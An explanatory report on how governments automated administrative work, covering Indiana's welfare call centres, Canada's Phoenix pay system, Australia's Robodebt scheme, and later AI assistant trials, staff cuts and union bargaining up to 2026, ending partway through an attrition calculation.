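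TIGTA recommended postponing the Austin closure until the backlog and hiring shortages had eased. The agency expected the closure to save $94 million over five years and would not commit itself until it had finished a review. It had paused its planning in June 2021, but by mid-November it had not told the Austin staff, partly to avoid disrupting the last stages of the Fresno closure. Austin had already lost 340 employees from its main processing jobs. The agency's data did not record why they left, but managers at the centre told the auditors that people were leaving because they expected it to close.

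## Automation that removed caseworkers and checks, 2006 to 2020

The staff shortages at the US tax agency mostly caused delay, because paper returns left unprocessed could still be handled later. Three later schemes, in Indiana, Canada and Australia, did more damage because they removed people who had been catching mistakes. Poor families lost benefits, civil servants received the wrong pay, and hundreds of thousands of Australians got demands for money the government had no legal basis for claiming.

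### Indiana's call centres

In 2006 Governor Mitch Daniels set out to replace Indiana's face-to-face welfare casework with a telephone and online system. He described the existing system as full of errors, fraud and waste. There had been fraud, including a case in which a caseworker and members of a church took $62,000. But *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) reports that the state's error rates for food assistance, though slightly above the national average, were lower than those of neighbouring Ohio and Michigan.

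That December the state gave IBM a ten-year contract worth $1.3 billion. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to the company's call centres, although the state still made the final decision on eligibility. Previously, a local caseworker had a list of families, met them in person and guided them through the application. The new software put each task into a statewide queue, and callers reached a different operator every time.

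Applicants had to prove their identity, their income and any expenses they wanted to deduct, so mistakes were common. A caseworker could notice a missing payslip and ask for it. The new system often treated a mistake as a refusal to cooperate, and the notice of denial did not say what was wrong. IBM wanted electronic records, so people also had to resubmit documents that the state already held on paper. About 11,000 documents were waiting for processing in December 2007, and by early 2009 nearly 283,000 had gone missing. According to the state's later lawsuit against IBM, one woman who missed her interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer lost her benefits, even though she had rung the call centre to explain.

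The state introduced the system in 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. It stopped the expansion in January 2009 because the system was working badly. By then 59 of the 92 counties, with 48 per cent of the state's caseload, were using it.

This gave Wu and Meyer a natural experiment. They used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in enrolment in the other counties from the change in the automated counties over the same period. The result is the effect of automation, provided that enrolment in the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Without this subtraction, the 2008 recession would have hidden much of the damage, because it was pushing enrolment up everywhere. The study used the records of nearly 3 million recipients and left out the two most populous counties, which were unlike any of the automated ones.

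The automated counties were poorer and more rural than the rest, but food assistance enrolment in the two groups had moved in parallel for 18 years. Comparing the automated counties with counties across the state border gave very similar results. Among programmes that IBM did not handle, enrolment in Social Security and Medicare barely changed, but enrolment in Supplemental Security Income (SSI) fell by 2 or 3 per cent, perhaps because caseworkers had been telling people about it.

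| Programme | Effect one year after rollout | Effect six years after rollout | How often recipients had to renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| TANF (cash for poor families with children) | −24% | None | Every 6 months |
| SNAP (food assistance) | −15% | −3%, not statistically significant | Every 6 to 12 months |
| Medicaid (health cover for people on low incomes) | −4% | −2% | Every 12 months |

The losses were largest where people had to renew most often, since every renewal was another chance to lose a document or miss a call. TANF families were also poorer than Medicaid recipients, which could have explained the difference. Wu and Meyer tested this by following people who had been receiving TANF, SNAP and Medicaid before the rollout. Over three years, enrolment in this group fell by 11.5 per cent for TANF and 4.2 per cent for SNAP, but hardly changed for Medicaid. Since these were the same people,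 the programmes' requirements must account for most of the gap.

Enrolment in TANF recovered fully, probably because few families stay on it for long and those who lost it would have left by then anyway. The Medicaid effect lasted longer but is less certain. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for the possibility that the same local events had affected neighbouring counties.

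The people who lost benefits at renewal were among the neediest. Those leaving SNAP in the automated counties had incomes 7.9 per cent lower, and disability rates 5.1 per cent higher, than expected from the comparison. High-poverty counties lost more recipients than others. The study could not separate the effects of the call centres, the strict treatment of errors and the faulty software, so a better-run remote system might have done much less harm.

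Indiana cancelled the contract in December 2009 and moved eligibility decisions back to local offices, where people could again meet a caseworker. Florida and Texas had started similar projects earlier. Florida replaced caseworkers with online questionnaires in 2004 and cut its welfare staff by 40 per cent, according to The Nation. The state relied on more than 3,000 community organisations, which received little funding or training, to help people apply. Texas hired Accenture in 2005 and cancelled the project two years later, after a trial in two counties had wrongly ended thousands of cases.

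### Canada's pay advisers

About 2,000 pay advisers in 101 Canadian federal departments and agencies entered promotions, overtime and parental leave into a 40-year-old pay system, answered employees' questions and corrected errors. In 2009 the government began replacing the system with commercial software, later named Phoenix. It also planned to move the pay work of 46 departments to a single centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The whole project had a budget of C$310 million and was supposed to save about C$70 million a year from 2016–17, mostly by employing fewer advisers.

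Between 2012 and early 2016, before the Phoenix pay software was ready, the Canadian government abolished about 1,200 pay adviser posts and replaced them with 460 advisers and 90 support staff at a pay centre in Miramichi. Many experienced advisers did not move there, so many of the centre's staff were new to the job. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) gives the number of employees whose pay each adviser handled.

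| Stage | Employees per adviser |
|---|---|
| In the departments, before the move | 184 |
| Expected at Miramichi on the old system | 200 |
| Actual at Miramichi, July 2015 | About 150 |
| Expected with Phoenix | 400 |

With each adviser handling 150 employees, the centre could serve about 69,000. It already had 92,000 and was due to receive another 92,000 with Phoenix. It would have needed about 1,230 advisers to handle all 184,000 at that rate, slightly more than the number of posts the government had abolished. The managers did not revise their forecast or hire more people.

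In 2012 IBM, which was helping to build the software, estimated that the work would cost C$274 million, but the approved budget was C$155 million. Instead of asking for more money, the three executives in charge removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay, and shortened the gap between the two launch dates from seven months to two. In June 2015 they cancelled the only pilot because the software had major defects and there was no time to reschedule it without delaying the launch. The auditors later checked 111 of the functions due at launch and found that 30 were missing. Of the other 81, a fifth had failed their tests, and nobody had tested them again.

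In January 2016, 14 departments and agencies raised significant concerns with the Phoenix executives about training, testing and the pay centre's capacity. On 11 February, the consultancy Gartner reported that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. It recommended starting with a few departments whose pay was simple and keeping the old system running alongside Phoenix. The executives did not consider this advice before the first launch on 24 February. They told the head of their own department that everything was ready, and he had no independent source of information. Officials told other departments that waiting was risky because there was not enough money or enough pay advisers to keep the old system going. The government had already cut advisers, which made it harder to delay.

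According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017), the pay centre had 41,800 outstanding pay requests in January 2015, 95,600 a year later and 494,500 by June 2017. The backlog first doubled before Phoenix went live, while the centre was taking on more departments, so the software was not the only cause. By June 2017, about 49,000 employees had been waiting more than a year for at least one request to be processed. In the auditors' sample, 62 per cent of employees received the wrong pay at least once in 2016–17, and the share with an error in a given pay period rose from 30 to 51 per cent over the year. The government owed 51,000 people a total of C$228 million, while 59,000 others owed it C$295 million.

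To deal with the problems, the government hired, reassigned or planned to hire close to 1,400 people on top of the 550 at Miramichi, more than replacing the 1,200 it had cut. It expected to spend C$540 million over three years, nearly eight years' worth of the promised savings. The Auditor General expected the final cost to be much higher, because the C$540 million did not include making the system work as originally intended. Statistics Canada avoided some of the trouble by paying its temporary staff for the 2016 census through its old system.

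### Australia's Robodebt scheme

For years, Australia's Department of Human Services had compared the earnings that benefit recipients declared with those that employers reported to the tax office. Each year it selected about 20,000 cases with the largest mismatches or the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer checked each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer when the person had been paid. The department could demand money back only after these checks.

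In 2015 the government decided to automate the process and use it on a far larger scale. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, began with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At the old rate, officers would have taken 43 years to review them. The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

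The department wrote to people, telling them to explain the mismatch online. If someone did not reply, or confirmed the employer's figure, the system divided the earnings evenly across the period the employer had given, which was often the whole financial year. It then recalculated the person's benefit for each fortnight and raised a debt for the difference.

An invented example with simplified rules shows how this could produce a false debt. Suppose unemployment benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and each dollar a recipient earns above A$100 a fortnight reduces it by 50 cents. Maria is out of work from July to December, correctly reports no earnings and receives 13 payments. In January she stops claiming and starts a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the financial year, which in Australia runs from July to June, and does not say when she started. The system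 spreads this amount over 26 fortnights.

| For each fortnight from July to December | What happened | What the system assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |
| **Debt over 13 fortnights** | **A$0** | **A$5,850** |
| **Debt with the 10 per cent penalty** | **A$0** | **A$6,435** |

Averaging gives the right answer if someone earned the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits do irregular work. According to Austaxpolicy, governments had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual jobs. A compliance officer looking at Maria's file would have seen that she stopped claiming in December and could have asked her employer when she started.

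A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, found that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. The law blog barnoldlaw reproduces much of the commission's overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The Social Security Act based benefits on what a person had actually earned in each fortnight, and the government had never changed it to allow averaging. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to the Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and wrongly stated that the way the department assessed income would not change.

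The department also made it hard for people to correct mistakes. It left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Some demands covered earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Many letters went to old addresses. In pilots in 2015 only about 40 per cent of people got in touch, so the department could have expected to average the income of most of the rest. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system.

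Staff and other officials objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, emailed the head of the department to say there had been "a very dramatic change" in how it assessed income and calculated debts, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. In July 2017 a senior tax official asked the department to stop using the tax office's data until it gave assurances about how it was using them. The scheme continued for more than two years after that, which the commission blamed partly on the failure of outside checks. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had concluded with considerable input from the department that its debt calculations were accurate. Ministers then cited this as proof that the scheme was lawful.

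The department stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it settled a case in the Federal Court, which declared that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a wider count of more than 500,000 victims. The scheme never produced the expected savings. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries.

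### Where automated processing did better

These three failures are a biased sample, because projects that go smoothly rarely attract lawsuits, special audits or royal commissions. Remote welfare services have also become normal. By 2016 every US state offered online applications, call centres or telephone interviews for SNAP, up from ten in 2002, according to Wu and Meyer.

Even Indiana's system did better at the application stage, where it brought in needier people. New SNAP recipients in the automated counties had previous incomes 8.9 per cent lower than the comparison predicted, disability rates 6.7 per cent higher and benefits per person 8.1 per cent larger. The extra difficulty of applying had mostly deterred people who were better off. The share of SNAP cases receiving too much money also fell sharply in Indiana after 2008, compared with the country as a whole, so some of those who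 dropped out were probably not eligible. Reducing fraud had been one of the state's aims. But the overpayment figures include the counties that kept their caseworkers, and they do not show how much of the fall was due to automation. Wu and Meyer doubted that the overall result was worthwhile, because the eligible people who lost benefits were mostly among the neediest.

Automation caused less trouble where staff still dealt with the claimant, as when US Social Security offices took retirement claims on terminals in the late 1980s. Australia also kept staff involved before 2015, when computers matched data to find suspicious cases and officers decided them. The royal commission thought these 20,000 or so reviews a year had probably already found most of the money people owed. If so, the department had been getting most of the benefit of automation without Robodebt, and the hundreds of thousands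 of remaining mismatches were mostly small debts or no debt at all.

### Why the mistakes got through

Some of what staff know about a job never gets into the manual, and an agency may not discover that it needed this tacit knowledge until the staff have gone. The Canadian government's more than 80,000 pay rules were hard to program, and pay advisers also knew how departments behaved in practice. Phoenix was designed to receive a new employee's details on the day they started work, but on average the details arrived 8 to 10 days later, and the pay then had to be corrected retroactively. Under the old system, advisers had presumably dealt with late paperwork so routinely that nobody thought of it as part of the design. The department building Phoenix never showed other departments a full list of what the system would do, so the people most likely to spot the gap had no chance to. An agency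 that lets an AI model decide claims or draft decisions could lose this kind of knowledge in the same way.

All three governments had also counted on the savings before they knew whether their systems worked, as the Social Security Administration had done with its staff cuts in the 1980s. This made the systems expensive to abandon. Canada's Treasury Board eventually had to let departments keep C$210 million that it had planned to remove from their budgets over three years.

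Each of them had evidence of trouble before the main rollout.

| | Early evidence | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 11,000 unprocessed documents about two months after the first launch | Added 47 more counties |
| Canada | A pay centre working below its old rate, and a pilot cancelled because of defects | Launched in all 101 departments and agencies within two months |
| Australia | Only about 40 per cent of people in the pilots got in touch | Increased the letters to 20,000 a week |

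Indiana's county-by-county rollout limited the damage, because more than half of the caseload was still on the old system when the state stopped. The usual safeguard for a payment system is parallel running, in which the old and new systems process the same cases and staff investigate every difference in the results. The old system continues to make the payments until the differences disappear. This is expensive because the work is done twice.

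In Canada, running the old and new pay systems in parallel would almost certainly have been worth the cost. Doing so for a year would have meant giving up roughly C$70 million in savings and paying to run both systems, but repairing the damage was expected to cost C$540 million. Parallel running would have exposed the missing functions and many of the pay errors before anyone received the wrong pay. The government would also have had to keep its experienced advisers in their posts until the comparison was finished, because parallel running could not have replaced them.

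Parallel running is harder for welfare, because making every family apply twice would be unreasonable. But the Australian department could easily have given officers a few hundred of the mismatches from its pilots to review in the old way, without telling them what debts the averaging method had produced. Comparing the two sets of debts would have shown how often averaging was wrong. According to the royal commission, the department did not properly evaluate its 2015 pilot or manual programme before launching the online system.

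Someone who received a wrong decision also needed to reach a person who could change it. Indiana's callers got an operator who did not know their case, and Canadian employees in the 46 centralised departments no longer had their own department's pay adviser. Australians could appeal to a tribunal, but the debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debts, so few could have known what to challenge. Some tribunal members overturned debts because averaged income did not prove a debt. The department then corrected those cases but went on averaging other people's income. Because the decisions were not published, other people with the same kind of debt had little chance of learning about them.

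The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It recommended that the agency consult frontline staff when designing new programmes and offer more face-to-face help to vulnerable people. It also recommended that agencies that automate decisions explain the process in plain language, give people a clear way to seek a review, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. An expert who saw Robodebt's rule could have found the error in a few minutes by testing it on an example like Maria's.

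## General-purpose AI in government offices, 2023 to December 2026

Indiana, Canada and Australia all removed staff before their software could do the work. General-purpose AI makes such cuts look safer because it can read a claimant's letter and draft a reply, and some governments have begun planning them. *Can AI replace government jobs?* (The Straits Times, October 2026) described a Dutch plan to cut 25,000 civil service jobs, about 15 per cent, in an AI-led efficiency drive. The plan exempts the police and defence, and the Dutch government expects it to save €3.5 billion a year from 2035. That is €140,000 a year for each post, more than most officials cost, so the figure presumably includes savings beyond pay.

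Experts told the newspaper that public services were behind private firms and that many tasks were still hard to automate. They also warned that AI could create work, for example by making it easy for the public to send in large numbers of complaints. Government trials should help to show whether they are right, but most published trials did not measure completed work.

### What the British trials measured

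From 30 September to 31 December 2024, the best-known trial gave 20,000 British government employees Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver* reports that 82 per cent did not want to go back to working without Copilot.

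The 26-minute figure comes from users' own estimates, which required them to guess how long a task would have taken without the tool. Someone who enjoys using it may well guess too high. If the figure is accurate, it is about 6 per cent of a 7.4-hour day, which across 20,000 people would equal the working time of nearly 1,200 full-time staff. Government Digital Service acknowledged that users found the tool less helpful for complex or data-heavy work.

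The minister's statement to UK Parliament (2025) described the method as robust and listed the four aims the trial was testing: greater satisfaction at work, less effort, better quality and less time spent on routine activities. The aims did not include departments completing more work.

The Department for Business and Trade ran its own pilot over the same months and did ask about productivity. It issued 1,000 licences, about 70 per cent to volunteers and the rest at random, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*. The department asked all participants to keep a diary of what they used the assistant for and how much time it saved. It also interviewed staff and watched some carry out tasks.

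| | Cross-government trial | Department for Business and Trade |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 across 12 organisations | 1,000 |
| Who received them | Staff across departments, roughly in proportion to their size | About 70% volunteers, 30% chosen at random |
| Main evidence on time | Users' estimates | Diaries from 32% of users |
| Time saved | 26 minutes a day | Small savings on most tasks, largest for writing |
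| Effect on output | Not an aim of the trial | No evidence of a gain |

The department "did not find evidence that time savings have led to improved productivity" (quoted in Civil Service World's *Copilot*, 2025). Some tasks took longer with the assistant. Users made presentation slides about seven minutes faster on average, but the slides were worse and needed correcting, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*.

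This is weaker evidence against AI than the headlines suggested. The Department for Business and Trade said its evaluation had no counterfactual, meaning that it did not compare users with similar staff working without the assistant. A pilot like that could easily miss a gain of a few per cent. A better evaluation would have compared the 300 or so people who received licences at random with those the draw left out. The department would still have needed a measure of output, and officials who write briefings and negotiate trade rules do not produce a standard unit of work as a claims office does.

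Both trials are also out of date as a guide to what AI can do. They tested the assistants of late 2024, which mostly drafted and summarised on request. Models have improved a great deal since, and agents can now work through multi-step tasks. A trial today would probably find larger time savings, but users' estimates of time saved would be no better a measure of output than before.

### Why saved minutes need not become output

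Suppose an appeals office has six clerks who prepare cases and four officers who decide them. Each case takes a clerk 90 minutes and an officer 60, and everyone works 450 minutes a day, so each group can handle 30 cases a day. An AI system then cuts the clerks' time to 60 minutes a case.

| What the office does next | Clerks | Officers | Cases decided per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI system | 6 | 4 | 30 |
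| Nothing else changes | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| Trains one clerk as an officer | 5 | 5 | 37.5 |
| Abolishes two clerks' posts | 4 | 4 | 30 |

If the office changes nothing else, the clerks will save 30 minutes on every case and say so in a survey, but the public will notice no difference. The clerks could prepare 45 cases a day, but the officers can still decide only 30. The office has to train a clerk for harder and presumably better-paid work to get a quarter more decisions, or cut two posts to save money. Managers have to decide to make either change, because neither follows automatically from giving clerks the software.

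Time savings are even harder to use when they are spread across many staff. Ten people who each save 26 minutes a day together save a little over half a post. But nobody has become surplus, and the minutes may come in pieces too short for another case. Staff may spend them checking the AI's drafts, improving their own work or reading the longer documents that colleagues can now produce. Some of this is useful, though it will not appear in an output count.

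The UK government's *10 Year Efficiency Projections* defines a cash-releasing efficiency as one in which an agency achieves the same output at a lower cost, so that it could directly reduce its spending. Saving staff 26 minutes a day does not meet that definition until a department employs fewer people, avoids hiring or spends less on something else.

In a November 2026 lecture, published as *Rewiring the state and the future civil service* (2026), the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, who heads the civil service, proposed small "Frontier Teams" inside departments, with permission to redesign services and the internal processes behind them. Tom Loosemore, who worked at the Government Digital Service in its early days, welcomed the proposal in *What the Cabinet Secretary's new Frontier Teams will need* (2026), but warned the teams against buying "a chatbot here and a copilot licence there"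 with the government's new £50 million AI fund. Earlier computerisation supports his warning, since police departments and British customs got more from computers after changing what their staff did. The teams are too new to have results.

### American cuts that came before the AI

The largest recent reduction in government staff had very little to do with AI. About 317,000 people left the US federal service in 2025 and about 68,000 joined, according to figures that Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, gave that November. In January 2025 the Trump administration, which wanted a smaller government, offered staff paid leave until an agreed resignation date, and about 154,000 accepted. Many agencies got general AI assistants only later. In August 2025, for example, the government's purchasing agency arranged for agencies to buy ChatGPT for one dollar.

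The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had lost about 19 per cent of its staff by October 2025, returning it to its October 2021 size. The losses included 8,300 people who processed returns, served taxpayers or updated computer systems, and 16 per cent of its IT staff. These figures come from the Treasury's inspector general, who warned that the cuts could delay the agency's IT and modernisation projects, according to FedScoop's *IRS moves operations employees to tax services for filing season*.

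The IRS then took more people away from technology. In December 2025 it moved 1,000 IT employees to its chief operating officer's division. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Shifts 1,000 IT Employees to Chief Operating Division* (2025) describes an agency relying more on technology because it had lost so many workers. Two months later the IRS told some IT and personnel staff that it was reassigning them involuntarily to Taxpayer Services for 120 days. They would work as customer service representatives or tax examiners, but the agency said neither job would involve answering the phone or dealing directly with taxpayers.

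The timing made this an inefficient way to get help. The details started on 22 February 2026. For people going into supervisory roles, the agency planned about nine weeks of classes and four weeks of support on the job, which would have left about four weeks of a 17-week assignment to work unaided. The classes would have finished in late April, after the 15 April filing deadline. Some of these staff may have been useful on the returns left over after the deadline. But the agency had found in the 1990s that people from unrelated jobs took longer to train, and in 2026 it was giving them a temporary assignment instead of a new career.

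One IT employee complained to FedScoop that the transfers took people who knew the systems even further from the work of modernising them. In the 1990s the IRS planned to bring in the machines before moving the clerks, but in 2026 it had already lost the clerks and was using its technical staff to do their work.

### Budgets that count on AI

The British government set budgets first and expects AI to help departments stay within them. The June 2025 Spending Review cut departments' administration budgets by 16 per cent by 2029–30 and required total savings of at least 5 per cent by 2028–29 (Markson, 2025, *Departments agree 16% admin savings and 5% total efficiencies*). The Labour government had dropped its predecessor's cap on civil service numbers soon after taking office in 2024, and it declined to set a new target. The Institute for Government, a London research body, approved of controlling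 "pounds not people", because a cap on numbers encourages departments to hire contractors or to keep expensive staff and lose cheaper ones.

A budget cut still implies fewer staff. If pay rises by 0.5 per cent a year more than prices, a budget 16 per cent smaller pays for about 18 per cent fewer people. The institute converted this into jobs by dividing the £11.2 billion administration pay bill by the cost of a typical civil servant. It estimated a reduction of between 29,000 and 40,000 jobs, according to Civil Service World's *SR25 admin efficiency savings could require 40,000 job cuts, think tank estimates*. The range is wide because the cost per person is uncertain, with about £70,000 a year giving the lower figure and about £50,000 the higher.

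The UK government has not given a separate figure for how many of these jobs AI would replace. Its *Departmental Efficiency Plans* list digital technology and AI beside workforce changes as common sources of savings. The technology ministry judged the digital and AI plans "credible and deliverable in aggregate", provided that departments kept investing in the basic systems they depend on. However, some departments' ten-year projections assume investment in years for which they do not yet have a budget.

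Ministers have made similar promises before. The Institute for Fiscal Studies traces efficiency drives back to the Efficiency Unit of 1979–83 and the Gershon Review of 2004. In 2021 the government promised savings of 5 per cent of departments' day-to-day budgets over three years, much the same as the latest target. Civil Service World's *Promising to do more with less has obvious attractions* notes that if the expected productivity gains do not arrive this time, ministers will have to add money or accept worse services. According to the Institute for Government, some departments lost staff in the cuts of 2010 to 2015 whose skills they needed again almost at once for Brexit.

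Pressure to shrink the civil service grew in 2026. In July the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a civil service that was "smaller and more strategic" (Civil Service World, *Civil service 'must become smaller and more strategic', Burnham says*, 2026). In August Joe Griffin, the Scottish Government's most senior official, announced that it would not replace some departing staff, including some leaders (Civil Service World, *Scottish Government*, 2026). The autumn Budget included plans for further civil service cuts, and the Institute for Government's *John Healey needs a reality check on civil service cuts* argues that the chancellor's announcements needed backing up.

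The Department for Business and Trade went further than most in linking its staffing to AI. By July 2026 it was carrying out a restructure it called "AI-enabled", less than a year after publishing an evaluation that found no productivity gain from its AI assistant. Civil Service World's *Technology cannot replace trust* (2026) attacks this as change by stealth and argues that reform "must be done with staff, not to them". The department's own evidence did not show that it could do the same work with fewer people, though it could reasonably reply that AI had improved since its pilot.

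In its November 2025 budget, Canada's federal government planned to reduce the public service to about 330,000 people by 2028–29, some 40,000 below its recent peak. It relied mainly on a spending review, attrition and early retirement, and listed AI among the ways to make offices more efficient. The Australian public service's AI plan, published the same month, included staff training and a government-run chat assistant and set no target for cutting posts. Ministers presented the tools as help for staff.

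| Government | Reduction | How AI is involved |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | About 249,000 fewer people in 2025, after hiring | Hardly at all, because the cuts came first |
| IRS | 19% of staff by October 2025 | The agency relied more on technology after staff had left |
| Britain | Equivalent to 29,000 to 40,000 administrative jobs | One of several sources of savings, within budgets already set |
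| Canada | About 40,000 below peak by 2028–29 | One of several ways to meet a spending target |
| Netherlands | 25,000 jobs, with full savings from 2035 | Central to the plan, though most of the effect is still to come |

Only the Dutch plan gives AI as the main reason the work will need fewer people, and it is a forecast. In the other cases, when ministers attribute the cuts to AI, they are describing how the government hopes to manage with fewer staff.

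### Bargaining in America

American federal unions have had less say over AI than they had over computer terminals in the 1980s. Impact bargaining depends on an agency recognising a union, and President Trump's order of March 2025 freed most of the Treasury from having to do so. In 1985 the IRS faced a legal case for refusing to bargain over a two-month move of 20 Denver employees. The staff it reassigned in 2026 had no assured way to make it negotiate.

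Congress has not reversed the order. In 2025 the House included a provision to halt it in the annual defence bill, but the Senate removed the provision, according to Wagner's *Union renews call for lawmakers to override Trump’s anti-union EO* (2026). The House passed a separate bill against the order that December. In June 2026 the American Federation of Government Employees was still asking lawmakers to act.

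Unions have won in court several times without getting their contracts back for long. In the autumn of 2026 a judge ordered the federal prison service to restore bargaining rights, but within days at least one prison refused to recognise its union branch, according to Wagner's *Bureau of Prisons is the latest agency ordered to reinstate union rights* (2026). At the Department of Veterans Affairs, a judge ruled in August that the agency had to keep its union contracts. In October an appeals panel found that she had gone too far in examining whether the department was complying with particular clauses, according to Wagner's *Appeals court seemingly OKs VA’s contested union contract expiration* (2026). The next month the judge accused the department of "subverting" her order but could not alter it while the appeal was under way, Wagner reports.

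The Pentagon ended most of its union contracts under an April order from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Unions sued in July, alleging that the department had carried out the order so carelessly that it took rights even from employees whom Trump had exempted, according to Wagner's *Unions sue to restore DOD collective bargaining rights, asserting ‘chaos’* (2026).

Another obstacle is deciding who can hear a complaint. The Federal Labor Relations Authority, which ruled on disputes over chairs and rest breaks in the 1980s, would normally handle bargaining disputes. The National Treasury Employees Union argues that staff covered by the order cannot get redress there. It believes a September 2026 decision by the authority supports its case for going to court, according to Wagner's *FLRA ruling puts ball back in courts’ court on Trump’s union EOs* (2026). Until the courts settle this, an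 agency can finish introducing an AI system before anyone establishes whether it should have negotiated.

New York state employees have stronger protection because it is written into law. The state's LOADinG Act, signed in December 2024, requires state agencies to disclose and review some of their automated decision systems. It also prohibits agencies from using AI in ways that result in the "discharge, displacement or loss of position" of their employees. This covers partial displacement, such as a cut in hours or pay, and the transfer of employees' current work to an AI system.

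A strict reading of the rule on transferring work would prevent most automation, since almost any useful system takes over something an employee does, while a loose reading would protect very little. It is also hard to prove that AI caused a job loss. An agency that loses 50 posts after installing an AI system can attribute the loss to its budget or to a reorganisation, as the Veterans' Administration did in Philadelphia in 1962, and the employees would have to show otherwise. Still, the act covers more than layoffs and applies even if management is unwilling to bargain.

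### What unions elsewhere are asking for

In October 2026 Britain's Public and Commercial Services Union (PCS) was preparing to ballot about 170,000 civil servants on strike action. According to Kaye (2026), in *The Re:View 16 October 2026*, the union wanted an "end to damaging job-cut programmes", a promise of no compulsory redundancies, a 10 per cent pay rise and steps towards a four-day week. These demands concern jobs and pay in general, but they would determine who benefits from AI.

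A four-day week is one way for staff to take the gains from AI as free time. On a 37-hour week, they would have to do the same work in 7.4 fewer hours, saving 89 minutes on each of the present five days. The 26 minutes a day that users reported saving in the Copilot trial would cover less than a third of that. The government could more easily grant the guarantee against compulsory redundancies, because it could still leave posts empty when people left, as the Scottish Government plans to do.

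Prospect, which represents many specialists in the British civil service, has focused on getting a say in how employers introduce AI. So far the unions have nothing as broad as the new technology agreements they sought in 1979.

Workplace agreements negotiated by the Community and Public Sector Union already oblige Australian public service agencies to consult staff about major changes, including changes in technology, that are likely to affect them significantly. Agencies can still go ahead if staff object. This duty would have applied before the launch of a scheme like Robodebt only if managers had treated the change as significant for staff, and the people most affected were claimants. In Canada, the largest federal union, the Public Service Alliance of Canada, opposed the job cuts and has sought contract limits on replacing its members with AI.

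### What the public received

There are few measured results on how general-purpose AI affects government services, and staffing changes made at the same time often make its effect hard to isolate. The clearest example is the US Social Security Administration, which aimed in 2025 to shrink from about 57,000 staff to 50,000. It put an AI agent on its national toll-free number to answer simple questions and direct other calls. It reported that the average wait fell from about half an hour at the start of 2025 to under ten minutes that summer.

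Some of the improvement was probably real, since an agent that deals with simple questions leaves staff more time for the rest. But in July the agency also moved about 1,000 local office employees onto the telephones, so part of the gain came from extra staff answering calls, and the offices they left had fewer people to see visitors. The figure also counted callers who accepted a callback as having waited no time, however long the agency took to ring them. Like the agency's office waiting times in the 1980s, it leaves out part of the queue. Neither the speed of an answer nor the number of calls the agent finished shows whether callers got the right information.

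In an audit published in October 2025, Canada's Auditor General put six tax questions to Charlie, a chatbot that the Canada Revenue Agency had introduced before the current generation of AI models. Charlie answered two correctly, while other publicly available AI tools got five right. Six questions are far too few for a precise comparison. The agency's call centre staff also did poorly, answering the auditors' general questions about individual taxes accurately only about 17 per cent of the time.

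These results suggest that a good AI model might improve on some government services, especially where human staff have had little training. They also show that an agency can test this at little cost. The Revenue Agency could have put a few hundred real questions to its staff, its old chatbot and a newer model, and had tax specialists mark the answers without knowing their source. It would have learned far more about the service that way than by counting calls answered or minutes saved.

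## Whether attrition and transfers could absorb the effects of AI

Governments computerised for decades with few dismissals because employees usually left or changed jobs at least as fast as their posts disappeared. Whether this happens again with AI depends mainly on how quickly output per employee rises.

### The arithmetic

An agency needs more staff when its workload grows and fewer when each employee completes more work:

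staff needed next year = present staff × (1 + workload growth) ÷ (1 + growth in output per employee)

The cut in posts is the number of present staff minus the number needed. Dismissals begin when this cut exceeds attrition plus the number of people who can transfer to other public bodies. Moves within the agency do not count, because they leave its total staff unchanged.

As an illustration, suppose an agency has 10,000 staff, loses 6 per cent of them a year through attrition and expects its workload to grow by 2 per cent. If output per employee rises by 5 per cent, the agency needs 10,000 × 1.02 ÷ 1.05, or 9,714 people, which is 286 fewer than it has. About 600 will leave anyway, so it still has to hire 314. If output per employee rises by 25 per cent, it needs only 8,160 people and cuts 1,840 posts. After attrition, 1,240 people have to transfer or lose their jobs.

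Both gains are within the range suggested for AI. The 26 minutes a day that British Copilot users reported saving would be a gain of about 6 per cent if every minute went into extra output. The Tony Blair Institute estimated in 2024 that AI could save a fifth of public sector workers' time, according to The Straits Times. Four people could then do the work of five, a gain of 25 per cent. Critics attacked the institute for using AI to make the estimate.

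| Growth in output per employee | Staff needed at the end | Posts cut | Attrition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in one year | 9,714 | 286 | 600 | Agency hires 314 |
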